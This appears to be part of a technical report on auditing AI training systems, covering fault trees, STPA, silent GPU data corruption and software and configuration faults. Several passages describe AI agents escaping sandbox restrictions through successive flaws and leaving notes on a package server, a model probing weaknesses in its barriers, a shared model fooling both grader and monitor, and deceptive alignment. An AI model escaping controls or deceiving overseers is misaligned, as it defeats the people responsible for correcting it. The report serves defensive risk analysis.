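### A worked tree for one training run

The following tree is deliberately small, and **all its numbers are invented**. The top event is that a wrong update stays in the model during one training run. An OR gate connects two branches to the top event, and each branch joins three events with an AND gate.

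- **Hardware branch**
  - A defective accelerator takes part in the run: 0.5
  - Screening before the run misses it: 0.6
  - The online check misses its wrong results: 0.1
- **Software branch**
  - The compiler or training code has a defect that produces wrong updates: 0.05
  - Tests before the run miss it: 0.2
  - Comparison with a reference calculation during the run misses it: 0.5

Each probability after the first in a branch is conditional on the earlier events. The 0.6, for example, is the chance that screening misses a defective accelerator when there is one. A real analysis would derive it from the measured recall of the screening tests.

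An AND gate multiplies the probabilities:

- hardware: 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.03
- software: 0.05 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.005

The tree has two minimal cut sets, one for each branch. Adding their probabilities gives about 0.035 for the top event, or roughly one run in 29. The sum is slightly too high because it counts runs with both kinds of fault twice. If the branches are independent, the exact figure is 0.03485. Vesely and colleagues say this shortcut is generally accurate to within 10 percent when the total is below 0.1.

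The hardware branch contributes about 86 percent of the total, so an audit based on the tree would assign most of the auditors to the chips. In this example, a defective accelerator is ten times as likely as a software defect, which outweighs the software branch's weaker check during the run. Someone who looked only at the checks would have wrongly started with the software.

### When the chip and its check fail together

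The calculation assumes that the online check fails independently of the accelerator. But if the check repeats each computation on the same chip, a faulty circuit may produce the same wrong answer twice, and the check will pass because the results match. This is a *common-cause failure*, in which several supposedly independent parts fail from one shared cause.

Let this happen in 20 percent of hardware cases. In those cases the check always misses the error. In the other 80 percent it misses 10 percent of errors, as before. The overall chance of a miss is

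0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.28

The hardware branch becomes 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.28 = 0.084. With the software branch, the total is about 0.089, more than two and a half times the earlier figure, even though the accelerator, the screening and the software have not changed.

The shared cause also changes the choice of repair. If a team improves the check so that it misses 1 percent of ordinary errors instead of 10 percent, the total falls only to about 0.067, because the check still misses every error in the shared cases. Moving the repeated calculation to another accelerator would return the total to 0.035 without any other improvement to the check, provided the move removes the shared cause. It may not do so completely, because two accelerators of the same model could have the same design defect.

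Vesely and colleagues suggest finding such dependencies systematically by labelling every component with things that could affect several components at once, such as manufacturer, location, temperature, energy source and maintenance. The analyst then searches for minimal cut sets whose members all share a label. In a training system, the labels might also include the settings file, the software version, the account that grants permissions and the team that wrote the code. If a grader and a monitor use the same AI model, that model should be a label too, because the same behaviour could fool both.

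A shared label shows only that a common failure is possible. Someone still has to decide which cases are real, which the handbook describes as the hardest and slowest part. The 20 percent in the example would be hard to estimate in practice, but the tree is useful before anyone knows the number because it shows that the total depends heavily on that figure.

### Failures that nobody thought of

A fault tree contains only the failures that someone thought of and, according to Vesely and colleagues, only those that the analyst considers most credible. They explain how this can produce false confidence. If engineers use backup parts to reduce the known risks to one in a million but ignore other events with a probability of one in ten thousand, they will think the system is a hundred times safer than it is.

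The small tree above has the same defect. It omits the network and the training data, although both can produce wrong gradients. If they added another 0.05, the true total would be much closer to one in seven than to one in 29, even with the common-cause failure included.

One reply is that an analyst can include a fault without knowing its details, for example as "an unknown flaw in any service that has its own internet connection". That event would have covered OpenAI's package server, but it is less clear whether anyone would have thought of agents leaving each other notes there.

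Using both methods also helps because they tend to leave different gaps. An FMEA row that appears in no fault tree may point to a missing branch, and a fault-tree event with no FMEA row points to a component that someone forgot. The team also needs to repeat the analysis after each repair. Vesely and colleagues note that a changed system needs its own analysis, and this applies to a server rebuilt overnight after an incident.

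These replies justify using a fault tree to direct a search, but not using its total as proof that a system is safe. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. If a developer uses a figure such as 0.035 in one, a reviewer should first ask what the tree leaves out.

### A model that looks for weaknesses

Fault-tree calculations usually treat failures as random events. They can be badly wrong for a capable model because, unlike a chip, it may look for weaknesses in its restrictions, so the times it gets past them are not random.

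Suppose, using invented numbers, that two barriers around a model each have a 1 percent chance of letting something through by accident in ordinary use. If the accidents are independent, the chance that both barriers fail is 0.01 × 0.01, or one in ten thousand. But if the model will find any usable flaw there is, the chance that it gets through both barriers is the chance that both contain one. If each has a 30 percent chance of containing a usable flaw, again independently, that chance is 0.3 × 0.3, or 9 percent, which is 900 times higher.

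After OpenAI closed one escape route in July 2026, its agents got out through a separate flaw within days. A calculation that treated the first escape as a rare accident would not have helped predict the second.

The objection applies much more to the probabilities than to the structure of the tree. A cut set still shows which barriers have to fail together, whether by accident or because a model defeats them. If a model can reach a weakness and try it repeatedly, the analyst can set its probability to 1 and check which other barriers still have to fail for the top event to occur. If there is only one, the developer has one effective barrier, even if the diagram shows several.

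Security engineers already think in a similar way. According to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), they take the attacker's point of view to identify what needs protection and where trust begins and ends. *From nuclear safety to LLM security* (2025) also lists several defences that need no probabilities, such as building a system stronger than seems necessary, dividing it into compartments so that damage cannot spread, and making it fail safely.

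The strength of the objection therefore depends on the top event. The numbers in the chip branch can stay if the top event is "a wrong update stays in the model". If it is "a model gets out of its restrictions and nobody stops it", the numbers are mostly guesses about what a model will attempt, and only the tree's structure is worth keeping.

### Losses without a broken component

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, disagrees with both methods on a more basic point. She sees safety as a property of the whole system, not of its components. An accident can happen even when every component works as intended, because the people and machines controlling the system fail to keep it within safe limits.

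Vesely and colleagues give a small example of the same problem, from when one of them was a marine draftsman. Separate groups drew the hull, wiring and plumbing of a minesweeper. When someone combined the drawings, they found that a drain from the deck above would keep one compartment's door from opening properly, even though the door and the drain were both sound.

Leveson's alternative is systems-theoretic process analysis (STPA), which she and John Thomas set out in a 2018 handbook. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) applies it to advanced AI and describes four stages. The Hugging Face incident can illustrate the method.

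The analysts begin with the losses they want to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them. Here the loss is harm to another organisation, and the hazard is that agents in a test can reach systems outside it.

Next they draw the *control structure*, which shows each process's controllers, the commands they can give and the information they get back. A controller can be a person, a team, a program or an AI agent. At OpenAI, staff could stop a test, and they learned about the agents' behaviour from alerts and colleagues.

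In the third stage, analysts ask how each command could be unsafe. A controller might fail to give a command, give it when it isn't needed, give it at the wrong time or stop it too soon. The unsafe actions were letting the hacking test continue on June 27 and restarting the tests on July 7.

Finally, they look for scenarios that could lead a controller to act in this way. One scenario is that the leaders restart the tests because they have never heard of the message board. Another is that on-call staff know about it but regard it as a curiosity.

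The package server did have flaws, and an FMEA might have identified the server as a risk. But no component on the worksheet failed on June 27, so an analyst looking for broken parts could easily have passed over that day. As *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control in AI* (2025) points out, every component in a control loop can operate properly while the state of the system and its surroundings still lead to an unsafe command and a loss. (STAMP is Leveson's theory of accidents, on which STPA builds.)

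STPA also produces requirements that a team can check. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) turns one hazard into the rule that safeguards and oversight must always match or exceed the actual capabilities and autonomy of the deployed model. A developer that uses its old monitoring system on a new model without further tests could not show that it meets this rule, even if the monitors are working as designed.

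However, the method doesn't normally assign probabilities, so it offers no direct way to compare a better online check with a second accelerator. Like a fault tree, it also depends on the analysts to think of the scenarios. For a multiplier that fails when hot, building a control structure is a roundabout way to reach a simple conclusion.

It would be a mistake to use only one of these methods on a whole training system. Fault trees seem better for silent hardware errors, where people can measure failure rates and shared causes matter. STPA seems better for decisions about stopping and restarting work. Graders fall somewhere in between, because a grader that crashes is an ordinary component failure, but one that correctly applies a bad test is closer to what Leveson had in mind for STPA. According to *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, teams can also use STPA on systems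 already in operation, as a post-incident audit would have to.

### How far AI developers have got

Researchers have adapted most of these methods to AI since 2025. *Introducing the ML FMEA* probably comes closest to covering a training system. It applies failure-mode analysis to each stage of developing a machine-learning model for safety-critical uses. *Monitoring Agentic Systems Before They're Reliable* (2026) cites it.

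*Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) proposes a broader version of failure-mode analysis called AI-FMEA. It links each failure to its causes, to signals that would reveal it and to controls that would limit it. The failures include bad training data, changes in outside software, unclear rules about when to alert senior staff and weak control over changes. The organisational entries improve on a list of parts, because the July incident involved reports that never reached the people who needed them.

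A failure-mode table can easily include rows that give an auditor little to do. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) includes a sample row in which the component is an AI system's alignment mechanism, meaning the training meant to give it the intended aims. The failure mode is deceptive alignment, in which a model appears to have those aims but doesn't. The cause is that training rewards outputs that trick human reviewers. An extended version rates the severity as catastrophic and the occurrence as low but not zero.

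For an audit, it would be more useful to list the reviewers or the grader as the component and deception as one possible effect. A team can look for the cause by checking whether reviewers gave high marks to misleading answers, but it can't inspect a "low but not zero" chance of deception.

*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025) traces causes in both directions between an AI system's features and harm to society, and analyzes how those features interact. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) describes how to map the steps to a failure with fault trees and similar methods, then assign a probability to each step.

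Such numbers are still unusual in work on catastrophic risks from AI. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a workshop report, finds that existing approaches usually express uncertainty through narrative or several scenarios instead of explicit probabilities. In April 2026, *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* judged that risk modelling for the most advanced AI was still at an early stage compared with risk modelling in other safety-critical industries.

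Much of this research is about what an AI system might do once people use it, and less is about the chips, compilers and shutdown controls behind it. It is unclear whether any developer has published an FMEA or a fault tree for its own training infrastructure. A developer would have good reason not to publish the full analysis, because an attacker could use a complete list of the minimal cut sets for its safeguards as a guide. A model that came across the list in its training data might be able to do the same. But the developer could publish the top events, the number of single faults that can cause each one and its assumptions about shared causes. Outsiders could then question the analysis without learning where the weaknesses are.

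## Inspecting every accelerator for silent errors

The fault tree for a wrong update used a made-up figure of 60 percent for the share of defective accelerators that screening misses. Real screening seems to be at least as bad. Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SDCs in the Wild*, studied defective GPUs in the clusters where ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, trains its language models. They compared three offline tests, and the best found only 37.5 percent of the GPUs known to be bad.

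### Why a wrong result raises no alarm

Accelerators protect stored data fairly well with error-correcting codes (ECC), which keep a few extra bits alongside each value in memory. In its most common form, ECC lets the hardware repair one flipped bit and detect two. Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao (2026), in *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training*, point out that three or more flips can get past it and that it doesn't cover arithmetic. If a multiplier outputs 22 instead of 24, the memory stores the 22 with matching ECC bits, and later checks confirm only that the 22 hasn't changed.

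A multiplier is a network of transistors, and a signal has to get through it before the next tick of the chip's clock. A manufacturing flaw or wear can leave one path through the network barely fast enough. Heat or low voltage can slow the transistors further, so a signal on that path may arrive in time when the chip is cool but too late when it is hot. The fault also appears only when the inputs send a signal along the slow path, so some numbers trigger it and others don't.

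Whether a defective GPU makes an error can depend on the data it processes. Zheng and colleagues ran the same matrix multiplication on three defective GPUs with different ranges of input values. In 32-bit arithmetic, two of the GPUs gave wrong results in every range, and the third did so only in certain ranges. In another ByteDance study, *Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale*, Lei, Zheng and colleagues (2026) traced one fault to a single execution unit on a chip, which made errors only when it ran a particular matrix instruction. The unit's ordinary vector circuits handled the same inputs correctly.

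The evidence on temperature and voltage is more limited. Ma and colleagues cite earlier reports of devices that failed only at certain temperatures or levels of use. But Zheng and colleagues saw nothing unusual in the temperatures or clock speeds of their defective GPUs. The error counters and status registers also looked the same as on healthy GPUs, so finding such a chip requires checking its computed results. The vendor's analysis pointed to wear, in which heavy computation stresses the circuits and gradually changes their electrical resistance.

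Memory can also cause silent errors, although Zheng and colleagues rule it out because ECC protects it. Lei and colleagues found a GPU that flipped one bit of a stored value without triggering ECC. ECC should be able to repair a single flipped bit, so ECC itself had probably failed.

### From odd servers to training runs

Large companies first described silent errors in their general computing fleets. In 2021, Dixit and colleagues at Meta published *Silent data corruptions at scale*, and Hochschild and colleagues at Google published *Cores that don't count*. Ma and colleagues cite both papers for the finding that defects in particular devices caused the errors, which appeared only under certain conditions.

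Such defects are harder to ignore in training because one job uses thousands of chips for weeks. Meta's 2024 paper on its Llama 3 models attributed six unplanned interruptions in 54 days, about 1.4 percent of the total, to silent data corruption. Google estimated that such corruption affected Gemini's training every week or two.

Counts of interruptions leave out corruption that nobody noticed. Lei and colleagues ran a detector inside ByteDance's training jobs and found 18 incidents, only three of which had caused a visible failure. At the same ratio, the six interruptions at Meta would imply about 36 incidents. The two companies had different hardware and tests, so this is only a hint of how many incidents Meta's count could have missed.

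### What the errors do to a model

The 15 defective machines that Ma and colleagues studied had very different error rates. On one, almost 3 percent of the values were wrong in a typical calculation of attention, the part of a language model that relates words to each other. On another, wrong values were rarer than one in a trillion. In the worst case, the errors changed the gradient at a single step by about 5 percent of its size.

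Errors of this size rarely show in the loss, but they change the weights. One machine trained correctly for 450 steps, then its model quickly drifted away from the healthy copy. Most models drifted at similar rates, even though some machines made far more errors than others. The researchers conclude that an error acts mainly as a trigger that pushes training onto a different path.

A model trained on a faulty machine is not necessarily worse than one trained on a healthy machine. After further training on the CosmosQA questions, most of the affected models disagreed with the healthy machine's model on about 5 percent of answers or fewer. Shuffling the training data differently on a healthy machine produced a disagreement of 6.7 percent. Most silent corruption may therefore do little more harm than an unlucky shuffle of the data, though it occasionally ruins a model. These tests measured accuracy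 on multiple-choice questions, so they don't show whether a model's safety training would be as little affected.

A defective chip looks like a software bug to the engineers running a large job. Zheng and colleagues describe ten ByteDance runs that started from the same saved copy of a model. The loss spiked in the first two runs and was normal in the next two. Four of the remaining six also spiked, at different steps from the earlier spikes. A software bug would normally appear at the same step each time, so the engineers stopped the job and looked for a defective GPU.

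A defect that visibly disturbs the loss only once in about 10,000 steps may affect ten or more saved copies of the model before the disturbance appears. Zheng and colleagues estimate that finding the faulty GPU by ordinary reruns would take nearly three times as much computing as the whole training run.

### Screening and known answers

Operators usually check for silent errors while a machine is out of service. The cloud provider in the study by Ma and colleagues tests each newly installed machine's communication links and computing units. It then has the machine train a small language model and compares the output with stored correct values. This last step, a known-answer test, is easy to repeat because the provider only has to work out the correct values once.

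The provider runs the tests again whenever a customer returns a machine. But a customer training a large model may keep the machine for months, during which the provider can't test it. At ByteDance, according to Zheng and colleagues, only 25 percent of the confirmed faults were found before the GPUs entered service. Another 25 percent appeared in the first two months, 10 percent within six months and 40 percent after about a year. The early tests may have missed some of the later faults. Still, once a GPU began to make errors, its error rate usually rose, which suggests continuing wear.

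The choice of test matters as much as the timing. A standard hardware diagnostic found 30 percent of the confirmed defects, and a stress program called GPU-Burn found 20 percent. PEPPA-X, which searches for inputs likely to expose errors, did best of the three. Generic tests keep a chip busy, but they may never give it the operation and values that trigger its particular fault. Tests built from real training work do better, and ten of the 23 GPUs that Zheng and colleagues examined in detail had failed such tests offline. A developer should therefore build known-answer tests from its own training code and data.

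Restarting a machine can also hide evidence of a fault. Lei and colleagues describe a GPU that a diagnostic had flagged for a memory fault. It passed every offline test immediately after a reboot, but a month later it corrupted data again, and the diagnostic reported the same fault. After an incident, engineers should test machines before restarting them if they can, and test them again some weeks after the restart.

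### A hundred defective accelerators

If 0.1 percent of the accelerators in a fleet of 100,000 are defective, the fleet has 100 defective accelerators. A screen with a recall of 40 percent finds 40 of them and leaves 60. A training job that then uses 10,000 accelerators chosen at random from the fleet will include about 6 defective ones on average, and the chance that it includes none is about 0.2 percent. To bring the expected number below one, the screen would have to find more than 90 of the 100.

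Running the screen again may find some of the 60 defective accelerators it missed, depending on why it missed them. If every defective accelerator has a 40 percent chance of failing the test each time, a second pass finds about 24 more. But if the test never produces the values that trigger the remaining faults, no number of repeat passes will find them.

A real fleet is probably in between. Suppose that 30 of the defective accelerators always fail the test, 20 fail it half the time and 50 never fail it. The table gives the expected number of defective accelerators that each pass finds, rounded to the nearest whole number.

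| | Misses are pure chance | Mixed fleet | Test cannot trigger the missed faults |
|---|---|---|---|
| First pass | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Second pass | 24 | 5 | 0 |
| Third pass | 14 | 3 | 0 |
| Still in the fleet | 22 | 53 | 60 |

In the mixed fleet, more than half of the defective accelerators would remain after the results fell from 40 to 5 to 3, though an engineer who saw that drop might reasonably think the job was nearly done.

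A test can miss very rare errors even when it uses the right inputs. Zheng and colleagues replayed the work that had exposed each defective GPU. Some GPUs produced an error every time, while the rarest error appeared in about one replay in 100 million. A tester would need about 300 million replays to have a 95 percent chance of seeing an error that rare. At one replay per second, that would take more than nine years.

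It is better to follow one test with a different one. If the three offline tests at ByteDance missed faults independently, together they would find 65 percent of the faulty GPUs. If the two weaker tests found only GPUs that PEPPA-X also found, the total would stay at PEPPA-X's 37.5 percent.

### Comparing machines with each other

A known-answer test needs a stored answer, which doesn't exist for a new training run. An alternative is to run the same step on two machines and check whether the results match exactly. Ma and colleagues did this with a healthy machine and a defective one. In one set of experiments, they also copied the healthy machine's results onto the defective one after each part of the calculation to stop errors from building up.

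Doing this for a whole training run would double the hardware needed. Large jobs already train many copies of the model in parallel on different data and combine their gradients, so the researchers suggest adding one extra copy that repeats the work of a different copy at each step. In a job with 100 copies, this would add 1 percent to the hardware and check each copy once every 100 steps. Ma and colleagues note that Google used a similar idea on spare machines while training Gemini.

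Exact comparison works only if healthy machines always produce identical results, and normally they don't. Computers round numbers as they add them, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. Zheng and colleagues made ByteDance's training deterministic by fixing the order of every calculation and message. They measured a slowdown of less than 0.01 percent, and debugging took 70 percent less time.

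SDCHunter replays a suspicious stretch of training to find the GPU responsible. It reloads the last saved copy of the model, splits the cluster in half and gives both halves the same data. As results pass from one group of machines to the next, the system reduces them to short codes and compares the codes between the halves. If the comparison doesn't show which half is wrong, the system runs a third group on spare machines. This takes fewer than 100 steps, and training resumes within an hour without the suspicious machines. The system then compares those machines offline with healthy ones, layer by layer, until it finds the first difference.

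SDCHunter narrows the search in stages because closer inspection takes longer. Comparing results only where machines exchange them slows the work by 4.3 percent. Comparing after every layer slows it by 37 percent, and comparing after every operation makes it take nearly eight times as long. Close inspection can also suppress the fault. When Zheng and colleagues added heavy monitoring to two defective GPUs, the GPUs' error rates fell. One of Ma and colleagues' machines produced errors at every step under light checks but hardly any under detailed ones, probably because the extra checks left the chip less busy.

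SDCHunter starts from a visible symptom, which a latent fault hasn't produced. An auditor can use the same technique without a symptom by replaying ordinary stretches of training on different machines. The auditor can also do this for old runs if the original run was deterministic and the developer has kept the saved models and the data order. That could show whether a GPU the company has since thrown away had corrupted a particular model. A matching replay rules out silent errors only in the steps it covers.

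### Checks that run during training

Lei and colleagues built a detector called AEGIS that checks calculations while the training run carries on. One of its methods uses simple algebra. If a chip multiplies matrices A and B to get C, then adding up each row of C must give the same result as adding up each row of B and multiplying A by those sums:

C1 = (AB)1 = A(B1)

Here 1 is a column of ones, so multiplying by it adds up each row. Suppose A has the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and B has the rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). Then their product C has the rows (19, 22) and (43, 50), with sums of 41 and 93. The rows of B add up to 11 and 15, and multiplying A by those sums also gives 41 and 93. If the chip had returned 23 instead of 22, the first sum would have been 42 instead of 41, exposing the error. For large matrices, the extra work is tiny compared with the multiplication.

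Ma and colleagues had been unable to detect errors reliably with checksums of this kind. Training usually stores numbers in a 16-bit format that rounds heavily, and the rounding can produce larger differences than the fault does. AEGIS avoids this by adding up the results inside the chip, where they still have 32-bit precision. In tests with artificial errors, the errors had to be about 10,000 times larger for the old method to detect them as reliably as AEGIS did.

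AEGIS also checks calculations that training already does twice. To save memory, a training program often discards intermediate results and recalculates them to compute the gradients. The two versions should be identical, so AEGIS stores a short fingerprint of each and compares them. When one of its checksums looks suspicious, AEGIS repeats the calculation during idle time before reporting a fault.

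ByteDance used AEGIS for 35 million GPU-hours, equivalent to 10,000 GPUs running for nearly five months. It slowed training by 0.86 percent and found 18 incidents, which came from 13 GPUs. Repeating work and comparing the results caught 12 of the incidents, and checksums and related warnings caught the other six. Incidents fell from 13 in the first half of the period to five in the second. Lei and colleagues attribute the fall to removing faulty GPUs, which seems likely, although the healthy GPUs will continue to age.

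### Real defects and injected ones

The ByteDance results and those from the 15 machines come from defective chips. Other researchers deliberately corrupt calculations on healthy hardware so they can choose where and when each error happens.

Altenbernd and colleagues flipped individual bits in one GPU's matrix calculations as it trained models with up to 1.3 billion weights. The effect depended heavily on which bit they flipped. The 16-bit format divides a number into a sign, an exponent that sets its scale and a fraction that gives its digits. Flipping a sign or fraction bit had no noticeable effect on the finished model. If the exponent bits are numbered from zero, flipping bit *j* from 0 to 1 multiplies the number by 2 to the power 2^*j*, which is 256 for bit 3 and about 18 billion billion for bit 6.

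Errors did much more damage when they occurred while the gradients were being calculated. Training programs usually clip huge gradients: if the overall size *G* of the gradient exceeds a limit τ, the program multiplies every gradient value by τ/*G*. But if a corrupted value makes *G* infinite, τ/*G* is zero, and so is every gradient after clipping. The step's work is lost, and the weights keep moving in the direction set by earlier steps. The experiment used only one GPU, but in a job that combines gradients from thousands of accelerators, one faulty chip could waste a step for all of them.

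Altenbernd and colleagues also tested a remedy that detects sudden jumps in the size of the weight changes and repeats the affected step. For their smallest model, injected errors raised the final loss from 3.50 to 3.61, and the remedy brought it back to 3.50. It slowed training by about 1 percent. However, they switched the errors off during repeated steps, while a defective chip might produce the same error again. They also injected errors far more often than real hardware produces them. In a separate experiment, one error in every thousand steps had no measurable effect on the loss.

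*TrainSDC* (Xia, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared errors in different parts of a model. Attention uses sets of numbers called queries and keys to decide which words are relevant to each other. Errors in these numbers barely changed the loss at first but left the largest difference at the end of training. Errors in most other parts caused bigger jumps in the loss that soon faded.

TrainSDC therefore calculates the queries and keys twice and uses a monitor that needs less computation elsewhere. It also multiplies all gradients by 2^15 during their calculation and divides by the same factor afterwards. Small gradients have many zeros in their exponents, so a flipped bit tends to enlarge them. After the multiplication, more of those bits are ones, so a flip is more likely to shrink the number, which does less damage. On two models with about a billion weights or fewer, the full method kept training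 close to an error-free run and slowed it by 1.65 percent on one and 6.76 percent on the other.

The method assumes that errors are transient, so a second calculation is unlikely to go wrong in the same way. All the incidents that AEGIS detected came from lasting defects that recurred on the same GPU. This weakens the assumption but doesn't invalidate it, because the same defect often gave different results on different occasions. AEGIS caught most of its incidents by comparing two calculations on one GPU. Both methods would miss a chip that makes exactly the same mistake twice, and finding it requires a second chip. *LLM-PRISM* (Tyagi, Hukerikar and colleagues, 2026) instead studies lasting defects, by simulating faulty circuits and injecting the resulting errors into training.

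### Recall against an unknown total

Recall for real defects can be measured only against defects that people have found by some other means, so the true figure for any screen could be lower than the reported one. Zheng and colleagues report that SDCHunter found 100 percent of the defective GPUs, but this means 100 percent of the confirmed ones, which exclude any GPU that no method has ever flagged.

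A diagnostic's recall, the share of faulty chips it finds, also depends on which chips are left to test. An earlier ByteDance study put the recall of vendor diagnostics at about 70 percent. Lei and colleagues ran such diagnostics on eight machines with known faults and found only two of them. They attribute the difference to the strict tests that all eight had passed before entering service, which had already screened out machines with easily detected faults. A developer that has screened its fleet once should expect lower recall from similar tests the next time.

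AEGIS detected the faults on all eight machines, although no single check caught them all. Its results in production are more informative: it found 13 of the 14 known faulty GPUs, or 93 percent. Lei and colleagues found the other one by replaying jobs and investigating crashes. Its errors occurred in a part of the model that AEGIS didn't cover. The true share may be lower, because those searches could also have missed some faulty GPUs.

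Injected errors avoid this problem because the researchers know how many there are. SDCHunter found 91 percent of them. But that figure applies to real chips only to the extent that the injected errors resemble real errors. An auditor should ask for both numbers, and for an estimate of the faults that no search has found.

### What full inspection costs

Lei and colleagues note that a thorough offline diagnostic takes several hours per GPU. If it takes eight, testing 100,000 accelerators uses 800,000 accelerator-hours. A continuous check that slows the same fleet by 0.86 percent uses about 20,600 accelerator-hours a day. One full inspection therefore uses as much accelerator time as 39 days of continuous checks, and it does not detect chips that fail the following week.

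Testing a random sample takes less time than testing every accelerator, but it is a poor way to find rare defects. If 100 accelerators in the fleet of 100,000 are defective, a sample of 1,000 contains one of them on average. A test that catches 40 percent of defective accelerators would find none about two times in three. Sampling is much better at exposing a fault that affects a whole batch. If one in five accelerators from a delivery were defective, running the same test on 50 of them would have a 98 percent chance of finding at least one.

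Sampling calculations over time makes more sense, because a defective chip usually makes more than one error. ByteDance reduced the overhead of AEGIS by running its checksums on only some operations. If a check covers a tenth of the operations and a chip makes one error a day, the check will take ten days on average to catch one. By then about nine errors will have gone undetected, so the developer also needs saved copies of the model from before the first error.

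Testing accelerators during a pause disrupts little work because they are already idle. A developer that has stopped training after a serious incident should probably inspect the whole fleet once, using several different tests based on its own training work, and keep continuous checks running after the restart. If it can do only one of the two, continuous checks seem better because they also catch chips that fail later.

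Some accelerators will remain suspect without clear proof of a fault. AEGIS gave 21 preliminary warnings, 11 of which were about GPUs with faults that engineers could reproduce. Six were about a single GPU over a month, and no offline tool could find anything wrong with it. Removing one GPU from a large fleet costs almost nothing, so a developer has little reason to wait for proof. The developer should still repeat the suspicious calculation on another machine first, because the fault may be in the software. In one case, AEGIS had detected a bug in the training software that wrote data to the wrong part of memory, and replacing the GPU would not have fixed it.

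## Finding faults in software, settings, tasks and graders

A bug in training software is present on every machine that runs the same version. If 10,000 accelerators use the same faulty compiler, an auditor learns nothing new by inspecting a second machine or comparing it with the first. Software faults are in one respect easier to find than chip faults, because one good test on one machine can reveal a fault that affects the whole fleet.

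Choosing which tests to run is difficult because a software fault may appear only with a particular package version, setting or input size. A program with 12 settings, each with three possible values, has 531,441 configurations. Fewer than 20 well-chosen tests can cover every pair of values, but they can miss a fault that requires three particular values at once. An auditor investigating past damage has fewer configurations to check, because only those the developer ran could have harmed a model. The auditor's first job is to find out which ones those were.

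### Listing what is actually running

A dependency inventory lists every outside package in a system, with its version and location. The usual next step is to compare the list with public records of known flaws. For most of 2026, that comparison would have shown nothing wrong with Brotli, the compression tool in which OpenAI found a flaw.

International Business Times UK's *Google's Brotli Bug Could Let Hackers Hijack Apps* (2026) explains that Brotli treated some malformed data as a request for more data. It then kept writing past the end of an eight-byte buffer, which could overwrite neighbouring memory. A Google engineer fixed this on February 27. According to iTnews' *Node2Shell flaw embedded in apps and dev tools far beyond Node.js*, he described the change only as one to "detect and report invalid stream earlier". The maintainers did not issue a warning or a new version until October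 21.

Unlike users of the official releases, a developer who built Brotli from its source code in March would have had the repair. An inventory is more useful if it records the exact source code behind each copy as well as the version number. The auditor can then look for repairs in the source that haven't reached the installed version.

The inventory also has to include copies of libraries inside other packages. iTnews' *Fixes for Google Brotli flaw arrive for Microsoft .NET, PHP and Linux* lists several programs that carry their own copy of Brotli's decoder, including pyarrow, a Python library that many machine-learning teams use to load data. A search for a package called "Brotli" could miss pyarrow's copy. According to the article, each copy needs its own update, and some self-contained applications need rebuilding.

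Even then, the old code may still be running. Help Net Security's *Brotli bug reaches far beyond Node.js (CVE-2026-111497)* (2026) reports the security company Aikido's advice to restart services after the update and verify that running workloads use the corrected component. A training job that started before the update can keep the old version in memory for weeks.

A vulnerable decoder exposes an application only if it processes data that an attacker controls, according to the security company Rapid7. Versions written in Go can crash but don't allow the memory overwrite. Specialists disagreed about how easily an attacker could use the flaw to run code. Red Hat had seen no reliable public method, while Imperva succeeded in running code on one build of Node.js after multiple attempts. Either way, the copies to update first in a training system are those that handle data from the internet or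 from a model.

### Checking settings by their effects

The simplest configuration check compares each settings file with an approved version. It will find a value that someone has changed, but not an approved value that was wrong from the start. It will also miss a program that is still using old values because it loaded the file before someone corrected it.

Testing what a setting does is more convincing than reading its value. If a sandbox should have no internet access, a small program inside it can regularly try to connect and raise an alert if it succeeds. OpenAI is adding automated probes that test whether its controls work. It warns in its technical report that security gaps can come from several seemingly unrelated changes over days or weeks, so a configuration that passes on Monday may be unsafe by Friday even if nobody makes an obvious mistake.

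Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes a fault that grew in this way, though in serving (running finished models to answer users' requests) rather than training. On August 5, 2025, a routing error began sending some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers configured for much longer inputs. At first it affected about 0.8 percent of requests. On August 29, engineers made a routine change to how they spread work across servers, and in the worst hour of August 31 the share reached 16 percent.

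Complaints surged after the second change, so an investigator might well have blamed and reversed it. That would have helped most users but left the original routing error in place. Anthropic eventually corrected the routing. An auditor who reviews only the last change before an incident could easily miss an earlier fault like this one.

### The fault behind a workaround

Another of Anthropic's three faults was in the compiler for TPUs, the Google chips that make up part of its fleet. A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It calculates a probability for each possible next token, and the software then picks one of the most probable. In December 2024, Anthropic found that its TPU software occasionally dropped the most probable token, even in a mode that should always pick that token. Its engineers added a workaround.

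The cause was a mismatch in precision. In a simplified example with invented numbers, the two most likely tokens have probabilities of 0.4012 and 0.4008. A 16-bit format common in AI rounds both to about 0.4004. One step finds the highest probability in 32-bit precision, which is 0.4012. If a second step then searches the 16-bit list for a token that reaches 0.4012, it finds none, so the most likely token is lost even though each step did its arithmetic correctly.

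On August 26, 2025, Anthropic deployed a rewrite that fixed the mismatch, and removed the workaround because it seemed unnecessary. But the workaround had also been hiding a second fault. To save time, the software used an approximate method to find the most probable tokens, and on TPUs this method sometimes returned completely wrong results. This happened only with certain model configurations and batch sizes (the number of inputs a chip processes together). The fault also appeared or disappeared depending on which operations ran before or after this method and whether debugging tools were on.

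Engineers can look for such faults with a *reference implementation*, a simpler and usually slower program that should give the same answers. Anthropic reduced the problem to a small test case that returned correct results on ordinary processors, which suggested that the fault was in the TPU version of the operation. A developer could run the same comparison routinely for every batch size it uses. The comparison would have to allow for normal rounding differences, so it can easily miss an error in the fourth decimal place, though it is good at finding a missing token.

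Debugging tools could make this fault vanish, so a test under special conditions might have passed despite the fault. It would be safer to record a small random sample of inputs and outputs during normal work and recalculate the outputs later with the reference program.

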